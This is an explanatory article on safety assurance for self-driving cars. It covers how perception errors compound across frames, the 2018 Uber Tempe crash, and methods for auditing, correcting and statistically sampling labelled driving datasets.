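# Human review and model ensembles in the safety of self-driving cars

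## Self-driving cars that learn from examples, and why people check them

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software, together called the automated driving system (ADS), do the driving that a person would otherwise do. Under the usual definition, from the engineering society SAE International, an ADS can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis, with or without limits on where it works (quoted in American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2018). SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5.

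At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives and the system helps with steering, speed or both. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, which Waymo claims for its robotaxis, nobody in the car has to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle handles all driving and monitoring itself and stops safely if something fails, but only within restricted areas or conditions.

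Those conditions make up the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances the developer designed the system for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats a stated level and domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a fairly narrow domain. They could drive themselves in daylight or darkness, but only on non-highway routes that Uber had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, and never in heavy rain or snow.

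### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car has cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. These sensors record the surroundings many times a second. For nuScenes, a public research dataset, the cameras ran at 12 frames a second and the lidar at 20, according to Scale, the company that labelled the data.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical way of turning those recordings into driving. Perception software first finds and classifies the objects around the car, marks out the drivable area, and estimates each road user's position and speed. Prediction then forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Errors in one stage can cause errors in the next. If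 perception classifies a walking person as a stationary object, prediction will forecast that she stays where she is, and planning may not slow the car.

Newer systems have less distinct boundaries between components. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, used to rely on many small models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but has since merged them into fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component fuses the sensor data into objects and other learned quantities, a second predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer checks those paths. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using single "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering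 commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that such systems can keep plenty of internal structure, despite the name. They are called end-to-end because developers train the parts together, towards the final driving behaviour.

If the software produces a list of objects, a person can check the list against the camera image, but if it produces only a steering command, the person can judge only how the car drives.

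### Labels, ground truth and two kinds of error

Perception models learn mostly from labelled examples. People go through recorded sensor data and mark what is there, or check the output of programs that do this. A label is the answer attached to one example, typically a box drawn round an object and the name of its class. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, also lists labels for relations between objects (this pedestrian belongs with that bicycle) and for areas such as free space. Developers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth, but people can make mistakes when creating or checking them.

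Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels in the training set. Developers then score the model on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Prediction needs less labelling by hand, because a recording already shows where each road user went next. Planning can learn from recorded human driving, which Waymo relied on heavily in the past, and from trial and error in simulation, where the software receives rewards and penalties for its actions.

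A missed detection occurs when the model fails to report a real object, and a false alarm occurs when it reports an object that does not exist. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) explain in *MTBF Model for AVs* that the car may fail to brake when it should after a miss, and may brake hard for no reason after a false alarm. They sort errors in distance and speed the same way, by whether the error makes the scene look more or less dangerous than it is.

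Counting these errors requires a convention for when the model has detected an object. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) cites a common one, which divides the area shared by the model's box and the labelled box by the total area the two cover. A result of at least 0.7 counts as detecting a car, and at least 0.5 as detecting a pedestrian, regardless of whether the self-driving car would have braked.

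### Why 99.9 per cent is not safety

Suppose a model checks ten times a second whether there is a vehicle ahead in the lane. Each result has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independent of the others. In an hour the model produces 36,000 results, of which 36 are wrong on average.

Oboril and colleagues calculate from German statistics that human drivers on the motorway have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. The model would make about 4.7 million errors in that time. If more than one of those errors led to such an accident, the car would be less safe than human drivers.

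Nearly all of those errors are harmless, because the next answer arrives a tenth of a second later and is almost certainly right. The software also keeps a record of what it has already detected. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker, which carries detected objects over from frame to frame, drops the stopped vehicle only after nine missed detections in a row, and it takes five more to cause a crash. If errors were independent, fourteen misses in a row would have a probability of 0.001 to the fourteenth power, or 10⁻⁴², so in practice they would never happen.

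But errors on successive frames are not independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and whatever caused the first error (glare, say, or a kind of trailer absent from the training set) is usually still there in the second. Suppose accuracy stays at 99.9 per cent, but the chance of another miss after each miss is 90 per cent, a figure invented for illustration. The 36 wrong answers an hour then come in runs that average ten frames. That makes 3.6 runs an hour, and about a quarter of them (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25) last fourteen frames or more, so a miss long enough to cause the crash happens roughly once an hour.

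Piazzoni and colleagues studied this effect in a driving simulator. They bypassed the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and fed it a perfect list of objects from which a program deleted entries at random. This let them vary how much of the time an object was missing separately from how long each gap lasted. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the overall share of time the software could see the object. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their own model cannot capture this effect because it treats every frame as a new situation. In 1,000 frames, one miss of 500 frames and a hundred misses of 5 frames both give an error rate of 0.5. The same mismatch is a problem for engineers who write a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *The missing link* (2021), the hazard lies in a sequence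 of misperceptions, while the component works on single frames.

A long miss also has to happen in a dangerous situation to do harm. Failing to detect a car that is pulling away does no harm. In drone recordings of German motorways, Oboril and colleagues found that vehicles travelling at 100 to 130 km/h spent 17.6 per cent of the time in positions where a miss could matter, mostly because they were closing on a slower vehicle.

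On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each switch discarded the history of her movement, so the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in for fear of false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down. She took the wheel a fiftieth of a second before impact, when the car was travelling at 39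 mph.

At ten classifications a second, the system classified the woman 56 times in 5.6 seconds, never as a pedestrian. A count of missed detections would still have shown very little wrong, because the system kept tracking an object at her position until the crash.

### Why people check

Somebody at Uber had decided, or had neglected to decide, where a pedestrian can be. Such decisions are hard to find in a machine-learning system because hardly anyone writes them down. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, assumes that engineers specify every function completely and then verify the product against the specification. Recognising a pedestrian is hard to specify in this way. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that a training set is a poor substitute for a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete and nothing guarantees that it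 represents the inputs the car will meet. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. "Person" is better, but it still doesn't specify which patterns of pixels the system should recognise.

The labels serve as the specification because nothing better is available. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports much the same view, that perception can be fully specified only by defining a training set. Reviewing labels is therefore like reviewing written requirements in other areas of engineering.

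Labels also determine how a model scores in testing. If labellers overlooked 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set, a model that finds all 1,000 will be marked as raising 20 false alarms, while a model that misses exactly those 20 will get a perfect score. If labellers also overlooked such people in the training set, perhaps because parked cars half hid them, the model may well have learned to do the same. Researchers can measure how often labels are wrong, and developers try to correct them as they go. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers flag wrong predictions and wrong labels from vehicles in use, send them back for relabelling, then retrain the model and deploy it again. Programs now do much of the labelling, but Abbaspour and colleagues still consider expert verification a critical check for complicated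 scenes, such as those with bad weather or several road users hiding one another.

Some cases are too rare to show up in an average. *Data card nuScenes* lists 503 boxes around wheelchair users (0.04 per cent of all boxes), 727 around police officers (0.06 per cent) and 1,072 around strollers (0.09 per cent). If accuracy means the share of boxes found, a model that missed all of these would lose about a fifth of a percentage point. Benchmarks often average over classes instead, which gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, but this helps only if someone has chosen to score the class. The nuScenes detection benchmark counts police officers as pedestrians and leaves out wheelchairs and strollers, so a person has to notice the omission and judge whether it matters.

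Finally, people must be accountable for the decision to put the car on the road, even when test results inform it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review and approval before deployment, followed by monitoring to check whether the cars meet the metrics used for approval. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB faulted Uber for not adequately managing the risks from its system's known limits.

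People can't review everything. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports millions of road miles a week and tens of billions more in simulation. An automated "Critic" checks them for bad driving so that engineers can focus on the most complex cases. Waymo reasonably argues that without the Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". However, according to Waymo's 2025 account, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. A weakness in that model could therefore affect all three.

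Developers can also build an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs a program combines by averaging or voting. If one model errs, the others can outvote it, but voting can't correct a shared error, in which all the models err on the same input. People make shared errors too, as when two reviewers overlook the same half-hidden pedestrian. How much protection human review and ensembles give therefore depends on what people can catch and what several models can catch together.

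## Finding and correcting errors in labelled driving data

An audit of labelled driving data starts with a written guideline, because reviewers need a rule for deciding whether a label is wrong. Several people then label the same items, which shows how consistently they apply the rule. Programs rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong, and people check those at the top of the list. The developer corrects the data, records the changes, then retrains and rescores the model. Most of the measurements below come from public datasets, especially KITTI, a collection of street recordings from 2012.

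### What goes wrong

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts about labelling between October 2024 and April 2025 for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). They worked for four research institutes and six companies in Europe, including a carmaker, several suppliers and a specialist labelling firm. Two researchers independently coded more than 50 hours of transcripts, and the team then discarded any labelling problem that had come up three times or fewer. Of the eighteen problems left, six concerned completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency. Four practitioners reviewed the list, and one of them, a safety expert at a carmaker, compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers already use.

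The team counted how often people mentioned each problem, which may differ a good deal from how often it occurs in the data. Many of the eighteen problems are organisational, such as reviewers never telling labellers what they got wrong. An auditor checking labels on screen mostly finds missing objects, wrong classes, loose bounding boxes, lost object identities and the results of inconsistent rules.

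*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) shows a missing label in a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. A black truck is within 25 metres of the recording car, but nobody has drawn a box around it. Labellers also often confuse similar vehicles, such as vans and trucks. One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues had used an American list of classes that didn't include trams, so labellers had no correct class for them. Boxes can also be loose, meaning too big, too small or off to one side. Another interviewee warned labellers against drawing boxes too small, because the car relies on an object's size to avoid hitting it.

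Labels for video also give each car an identity number so that software can follow it from frame to frame. If the number jumps to a different car 20 metres away within a tenth of a second, the labels imply a speed of 720 km/h. Prediction models trained on these tracks then learn from a movement that never happened.

An unclear rule produces errors even when labellers are careful. One interviewee recalled doubts over whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. If one labeller decides yes and another no, both may have followed their instructions. The interviewees mentioned insufficient guidance more often than any other accuracy problem, and ambiguous instructions more often than any other consistency problem.

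### Writing the guideline

Labelling guidelines must specify how small a distant car can be before labellers leave it out, and whether the box around a partly hidden person should cover the whole body or only the visible part. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, found that their labellers differed on the second question. The researchers consider both approaches valid if the choice suits the purpose of the data.

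Chan, Li and colleagues at the University of Warwick wrote three guidelines and relabelled the vehicles in the same 1,449 KITTI frames under each (*The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, 2024). The strict guideline excluded vehicles smaller than 15 by 15 pixels or less than 20 per cent visible, and required boxes to fit the visible part of a vehicle to within 3 pixels. Under the generous guideline, the annotator, who was one of the researchers, had to label every vehicle a person could make out. Under the deletion guideline, the annotator only removed boxes that contained no visible vehicle or duplicated another box.

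Even with these rules, roughly a tenth of the labels remained open to interpretation. To decide whether 20 per cent of a car is visible, a labeller has to guess the size of the hidden part. It is also unclear how much of a car is hidden when it is seen through the windows of another car. The 3-pixel allowance can matter a lot for small cars. An 18-by-18 box round a 15-by-15 car has 44 per cent too much area, and the overlap between the two is 225/324, or 0.69. If the larger box is the label, a detector that outlines the car perfectly will fail the usual 0.7 test.

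Longer labelling guidelines do not necessarily help. An expert at a labelling firm told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers "should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines". Another reported that labellers often have no idea what the data will be used to train, and say they would do better if they knew. Labellers also need a way to flag situations that the guidelines' writers did not foresee. If a flagged case leads to a rule change, someone has to check the older labels against the new version.

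### Measuring agreement

Two labellers who agree on 90 per cent of items may be doing well or badly, depending on how often they would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned classes at random, at his or her usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people sort the same 100 figures into pedestrians and riders:

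| | Second labeller: pedestrian | Second labeller: rider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: pedestrian | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First labeller: rider | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 85 + 5 = 90 figures, so pₒ is 0.90. Each uses "pedestrian" 90 per cent of the time. By chance, both would say "pedestrian" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of figures and "rider" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. It is low because the labellers often disagree about riders. Of the 15 figures that at least one labeller called a rider, they agreed on only 5.

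If half the figures were riders and the labellers again disagreed on ten, with each calling five of those riders, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. So the same 90 per cent agreement can give very different kappas. Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 for their coding of the interviews and mistakenly equate it with 80 per cent agreement. The two are equal only if chance agreement is zero.

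A low kappa may come from a vague rule, tired labellers or pictures too dark to read, and checking the disputed items usually reveals the cause. A high kappa means only that people apply the same rule. If everyone follows a guideline that says to label people on scooters as vehicles, kappa will be 1 even though those labels are wrong. Kappa is also calculated only from items that both people judged, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom both overlooked.

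### Ranking the suspects

Checking every label again could take as much work as the original labelling. Rottmann and Reese, in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, cite a German estimate of about an hour and a half to label every pixel of one street image. Kang and colleagues describe a self-driving development centre where expert auditors check labels from outside vendors, but the centre can't afford to have them check every one. Programs therefore rank labels so that people can check the most doubtful ones first.

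One method, from Rottmann and Reese, searches for places where a trained network predicts an object and the labels show none. Since the network may be wrong, a second program uses the predicted object's shape and the network's uncertainty to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct. A reviewer then checks the predictions with a high estimated probability. On four public datasets, between 47.5 and 67.5 per cent of these cases were real label errors. The network should not be trained on the labels under review, because it may memorise their mistakes. Developers can avoid this by splitting the data into, say, five parts, training on four and checking the fifth, then rotating.

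Another method uses the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the label and that training is meant to reduce. If a well-trained model still has a large loss on one label, the label may be wrong. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues added up the losses for class and position for each box, then reviewed the 200 boxes with the highest totals in each of several datasets. In KITTI they found 96 errors, of which 75 were boxes around nothing visible. Some of these boxes followed a road user who had passed behind a bus. In BDD100k, a driving dataset from Berkeley, they found 34 errors, mostly wrong classes.

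None of the 96 KITTI errors was a missing object, although KITTI has many, as the pedestrian study below shows. In COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the top 200 also contained almost no missing objects, but when Schubert and colleagues restricted the list to predictions that barely overlapped any label, they found 125. An auditor who wants to find missing objects has to search for them separately.

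Fixy, the program that Kang and colleagues published in 2022, learned from existing labels how common each box volume and speed was, so it rated 30 mph as likely for a car and 300 mph as unlikely. It also linked boxes from frame to frame into tracks. If a detector reported an object of plausible size and speed over several frames, and no human had labelled it, Fixy ranked it higher on the list of possible errors. It flagged the black truck in the Lyft data this way. Fixy found up to 75 per cent of the errors it was designed to find, with twice the precision of hand-written rules. However, the labels it learned from contained errors, and it could find a missing object only if a detector had reported it.

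Researchers often test such methods on errors they have planted, which makes the methods look better than they are. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues deleted labels, changed classes and added labels for objects that weren't there, then trained a network to detect these errors. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network found 96 per cent of the planted errors, and 40 per cent of its flags were correct. It found 70 per cent of real errors, but under 7 per cent of its flags were correct, so a reviewer would have to check about fifteen to find one error.

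The real errors in this test are the 459 on a list that the team released for Cityscapes. Reviewers found 228 by checking suspects from Rottmann and Reese's method and 231 more by checking suspects from the new network. The team does not claim that the list is complete, and it omits errors that both methods overlooked, so the true detection rate is probably below 70 per cent. The network also did slightly better without the camera image, when it received only the labels, another network's predictions and a map of where the two differed. It seems to rely mainly on the other network's disagreement with the labels, which is absent where that network makes the same mistake as the labellers.

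### Having people judge the boxes

Measuring how many errors a ranking overlooks requires people to search the images without it. In their KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues had crowd workers search 1,497 images, in which the original labels showed 896 pedestrians. Some workers drew boxes round every person they could see. Others first marked each person with a point and then drew boxes round the points.

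For each box, eleven people answered whether it contained a real human, and eleven answered what the human was doing. Where they disagreed strongly, eleven more answered each question. The researchers then multiplied the share who saw a human by the share who said the human was standing or walking. If those shares are 10 of 11 and 9 of 11, the box scores 10/11 × 9/11 = 0.74. This soft label shows how uncertain the answers were, which a yes-or-no label would not. Three experts also rated 200 of the boxes, and those they called "maybe" had an average score of 0.48. A search of 200 images found only two people whom the crowd workers had missed.

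The researchers' strict count includes only boxes that score at least 0.8 and are at least 25 pixels tall, and leaves out regions that KITTI marks as "don't care". They find 206 errors in the original labels this way: 97 missing pedestrians, and 109 whose original box overlapped the new one by less than half. They divide 206 by the sum of 206 and the 896 original labels, and report the result as 18 per cent. When they lower the score threshold to 0.5 and include tiny figures and the "don't care" regions, they count 862 errors, or 49 per cent. Much of the increase comes from people who did not have to be labelled under KITTI's rules, so 18 per cent is the fairer figure.

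Automatic ranking would have shown reviewers only some of these errors. For this test, the researchers counted 330 errors after restoring the "don't care" regions. Boxes proposed by the detector Cascade R-CNN covered 260 of them and those proposed by YOLOX covered 186, so the two detectors missed 21 and 44 per cent. With tiny and doubtful figures included, they missed up to 66 per cent. The detectors were the main weakness, because a reviewer never sees a pedestrian the detector has not proposed. Both rarely proposed small figures, which Penquitt and colleagues attributed to how few the training labels contained, so the detectors had learned the gaps in the labels they were supposed to check.

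Careless judging can add more errors to a dataset than it removes. This happened in the cheapest version of the review, in which eleven people answered the single question "Is it a pedestrian?" for each box. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a box's score was 0.41 wide on average, compared with 0.24 for the full procedure, which used about 48 answers a box. With an interval that wide, a box near the threshold can easily fall on the wrong side by chance.

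### Correcting, recording and rescoring

A useful record of a label change includes the old label, the new label, the reviewers' votes and the version of the guideline they applied. Saeeda and colleagues heard of teams that share such decisions in meetings and soon forget them. The corrected dataset also needs a version number, so that anyone can tell which labels were used to compute a given score.

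Correcting a test set can raise a model's score without changing the model. All the detectors in the Warwick study scored better after Chan and colleagues deleted the clearly wrong boxes, about 13 per cent of the total, from the test labels. The detectors no longer lost points for failing to find vehicles that nobody could see. The team warns that this can falsely suggest better performance on the road. They also hope that higher scores will improve public confidence in automated vehicles, but a higher score for the same detector is no reason to trust it more.

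A developer can separate the effect of better training from that of easier testing only by training on both versions of the labels and testing each model on both. Chan and colleagues did this with three detectors and four sets of labels (the original and three new ones), which gave 48 scores. They used mAP50, a common measure that is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts if its overlap with the label is at least 0.5. Better labels raised mAP50 by up to 9 per cent.

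Detectors trained on labels from the generous guideline did best when the team tested them on labels from either the strict or the generous guideline. The generous labels also included many more small and half-hidden vehicles, so part of the gain may come from extra examples. Removing the 612 clearly wrong boxes (8.2 per cent of the original labels) from the training data helped two of the detectors but lowered the score of DETR, a newer type, by 3 to 4 points out of 100. The researchers suggest that DETR needs more data than was left, or that the wrong boxes somehow helped it generalise. The dataset is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

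### How much noise a network tolerates

*Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) reports that newer detectors generally cope better with wrong labels than older ones, with the DETR family among the most robust. This lends some support to the objection that audits are a poor use of money because networks tolerate wrong labels. Schubert and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the training labels in BDD100k at random, in equal parts by deleting labels, changing their class, shifting them and adding false ones. One detector's mAP50 fell from 52.1 to 50.3, and another's from 56.8 to 52.9. For aerial photographs, *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) reports a loss of less than 2 points with up to 60 per cent missing or extra labels.

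This tolerance is possible because the right label can remain the most common even when many labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and labellers give 20 per cent of pedestrians a wrong class at random. Each of the nine wrong classes then gets about 2 per cent of the pedestrians, while 80 per cent keep the right label. A network that learns these proportions will still predict "pedestrian". With C classes, the right label stays the most common as long as the error rate is below (C − 1)/C, which is 90 per cent for ten classes. Schubert and colleagues prove a related result for the loss, assuming that errors are random and the network learns the label frequencies well.

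Errors in bounding boxes are less likely to cancel out. In the same aerial photographs, 30 per cent noise in the boxes cut mAP by nearly half. The objects there are tiny, and a shift of a few pixels matters more for a tiny box than for a large one. Distant pedestrians present a similar problem, though the result may not carry over to driving.

Errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out. Suppose the guideline leads everyone to label people on scooters as vehicles, and one pedestrian in a hundred rides a scooter. The error rate is only 1 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the random example, but every label for a person on a scooter is wrong, so the network learns to classify them as vehicles. If the same guideline governs the test set, the test will count this mistake as correct, just as it does when labellers overlook the same people in both sets. Neither a lower average error rate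 nor a higher test score will reveal the problem.

The evidence that systematic label errors teach models incorrect patterns is weaker than the evidence that models tolerate some label errors. One practitioner told Saeeda and colleagues that systematic errors have this effect, but that is an opinion from experience. Schubert and colleagues added errors at random, so their experiment didn't test errors with a pattern. The KITTI detectors that rarely proposed small pedestrians come closest to a direct observation. Still, the claim rests only on the ordinary assumption that networks learn what their labels consistently show.

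Test labels therefore deserve the most careful audit. Schubert and colleagues also argue that, because models can generalise well despite noisy training labels, the test set should contain as few errors as possible so that this generalisation can be measured. If different people labelled the test set under a separately written guideline, it would also be less likely to repeat the patterns in the training data.

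### When programs label and people verify

Automatic labelling saves time because people can check a box much faster than they can draw one. In the KITTI study, drawing a box took a crowd worker 44 seconds on average, while a yes-or-no answer about an existing box took about 3.4 seconds. If a program draws the boxes, people can check many more of them, or several people can judge each one. A program that labels a finished recording can also use later frames to identify an object that was unclear at first.

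When a tool labels images first, the reviewer approves labels instead of searching for objects, and missing objects become harder to catch. A reviewer can reject a wrong box by looking only at that box, but has to search the whole image to notice an unlabelled pedestrian, and has little reason to do so when the existing boxes are good. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators trust the tools too much and approve labels without properly checking them. The team also heard that some large general-purpose models overlook rare objects.

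Errors are also more often systematic when programs do the labelling. A program tends to repeat a mistake wherever a similar scene occurs, while tired people overlook different things on different days. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) describes some noise in automatic labels as inevitable and finds that it lowers the performance of detectors trained on them. The KITTI subset that the Warwick team corrected may be an example. A program produced its labels by converting three-dimensional boxes into flat ones and linking them across frames, which can easily leave a box round a car that is completely hidden.

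Comparing the labels with a detector's output does little to catch missed people if the detector resembles the program that made the labels, because both may miss the same ones. A developer can instead have people label some images without seeing the program's boxes, then compare the two sets of labels. Rarer misses require more images. The developer can also delete some correct boxes before review and count how many the reviewers restore. If they restore 60 out of 100, they are probably overlooking many of the program's omissions too.

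## Deciding how many items to check

A list of the most suspicious labels helps reviewers find errors, but they can't use it to estimate how many errors the whole dataset contains, because the labels at the top are worse than the rest. For that estimate, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend a random sample. If every item has the same chance of selection, the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the dataset, within a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. If 5 per cent of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, the margin is plus or minus 4 percentage points for a sample of 100 and 2.75 for a sample of 200. Klie and colleagues report that most labelling projects check fairly small samples and don't justify the size.

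### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check n random labels and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, each label has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, and the probability that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

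p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credit to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

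To claim that fewer than 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a developer needs to check about 3,000 labels and find no errors. A dataset of ten million labels needs practically the same sample size as one of 100,000. The same calculation determines how many crash-free miles it takes to show that a car is safe.

A single error in the sample raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 labels with one error support a claim of only 1.6 errors in 1,000, rather than 1 in 1,000. Correcting that label doesn't restore the original claim, because the sample is used to estimate the error rate among the labels that nobody checked. Even if the dataset has only 1 error in 10,000 labels, a tenth of the claimed rate, a sample of 3,000 has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

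The rule also ignores everything the developer knew beforehand. If the same labellers got 2 per cent of labels wrong in earlier batches, a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence of improvement, because it would occur 13 per cent of the time even if the error rate had not changed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that analysts should include such knowledge in the calculation, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions if someone later uses it as a best estimate. In a safety claim, however, the developer would choose which prior knowledge to include, and has an interest in the result. An outsider can check the 3/n bound more easily.

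### What counts as one item

Reviewers who want to count overlooked pedestrians have to sample whole images and search each one, because a sample of boxes can't include pedestrians who were never boxed. Klie and colleagues also prefer whole images because the formulas assume that errors are independent, and box errors in the same image often occur together.

A claimed error rate means different things for objects and for images. If each object has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong label, and each image contains 20 objects, about 2 per cent of images will contain an error. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 images" is therefore a much stricter standard than "fewer than 1 in 1,000 objects".

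Neighbouring video frames are not independent either. At 12 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover just over four minutes of driving, perhaps on one street in one kind of weather. A developer should draw frames from many separate drives, or treat each short recording as one item.

The standard also has to allow for labels with no clear right answer. In the Warwick study, a tenth of labels were disputable, which is a hundred times the error rate in a 1-in-1,000 claim. Such a claim makes sense only if the guideline settles the disputable cases or the developer reports them separately. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem when experts spot-check people who compare answers from language models. When neither answer is clearly better, the checks are less reliable at distinguishing good annotators from bad ones.

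### Reviewers who miss errors

A sample may appear free of errors because the reviewers missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a trial reports no adverse effects, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

If reviewers notice 80 per cent of errors, the probability that a random label is wrong and a reviewer notices is 0.8p. The rule of three then gives 0.8p ≈ 3/n, and a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 needs 3/0.0008 = 3,750 labels without a reported error. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives the more exact formula that vets use to show that a herd is free from disease:

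n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − d × p)

Here C is the confidence required, d the detection rate and p the error rate to rule out. With C = 0.95, d = 0.8 and p = 0.001, n is 3,744. The formula assumes that reviewers raise no false alarms, which is reasonable if someone double-checks every error they report.

The 80 per cent is an assumption for illustration. A developer can estimate the real figure by deleting some boxes and measuring the share that reviewers restore. This estimate will be too high if the deleted boxes are easier to notice than the ones labellers missed. Other kinds of error need their own estimates.

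Green (2025), in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, warns that uncertainty about the detection rate is likely to raise the number of items needed. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 60 or 100 per cent, averaging 80. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that no errors are reported in 3,750 labels is 10.5 per cent at the lower rate and 2.4 per cent at the higher. The average, 6.5 per cent, exceeds the permitted 5, so the sample has to grow to about 4,130.

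No sample is large enough if the detection rate is zero, as it is when reviewers follow the same mistaken guideline as the labellers.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Klie and colleagues recommend labelling in batches, so that a developer can correct the guideline or retrain people before they label everything. The developer then has to decide whether to accept each batch. Factories have long made such decisions by acceptance sampling, which the United States military originally used to check equipment on delivery. An inspector checks a fixed number of items and rejects the whole batch if more than a set number are defective.

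To choose how many items to check and how many errors to allow, the developer decides which error rate is good enough and which is unacceptable, then how often to tolerate rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. Under one of Klie and colleagues' plans for batches of 1,000 items, the developer checks 428 and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong. This leads to accepting at least 99 per cent of batches with a 1 per cent error rate, and at most 10 per cent of batches with a 3 per cent error rate. Batches with error rates between those two may be accepted or rejected.

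Published projects often use simpler rules. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), whose annotators judged videos, inspected a random 20 per cent of each batch and gave the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10 per cent of the inspected items were wrong. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a collection of text prompts for AI safety, project leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items. *AIMS.au* (2025), which labelled company statements on modern slavery, inspected ten random documents a week during its first phase and gave the annotators corrections.

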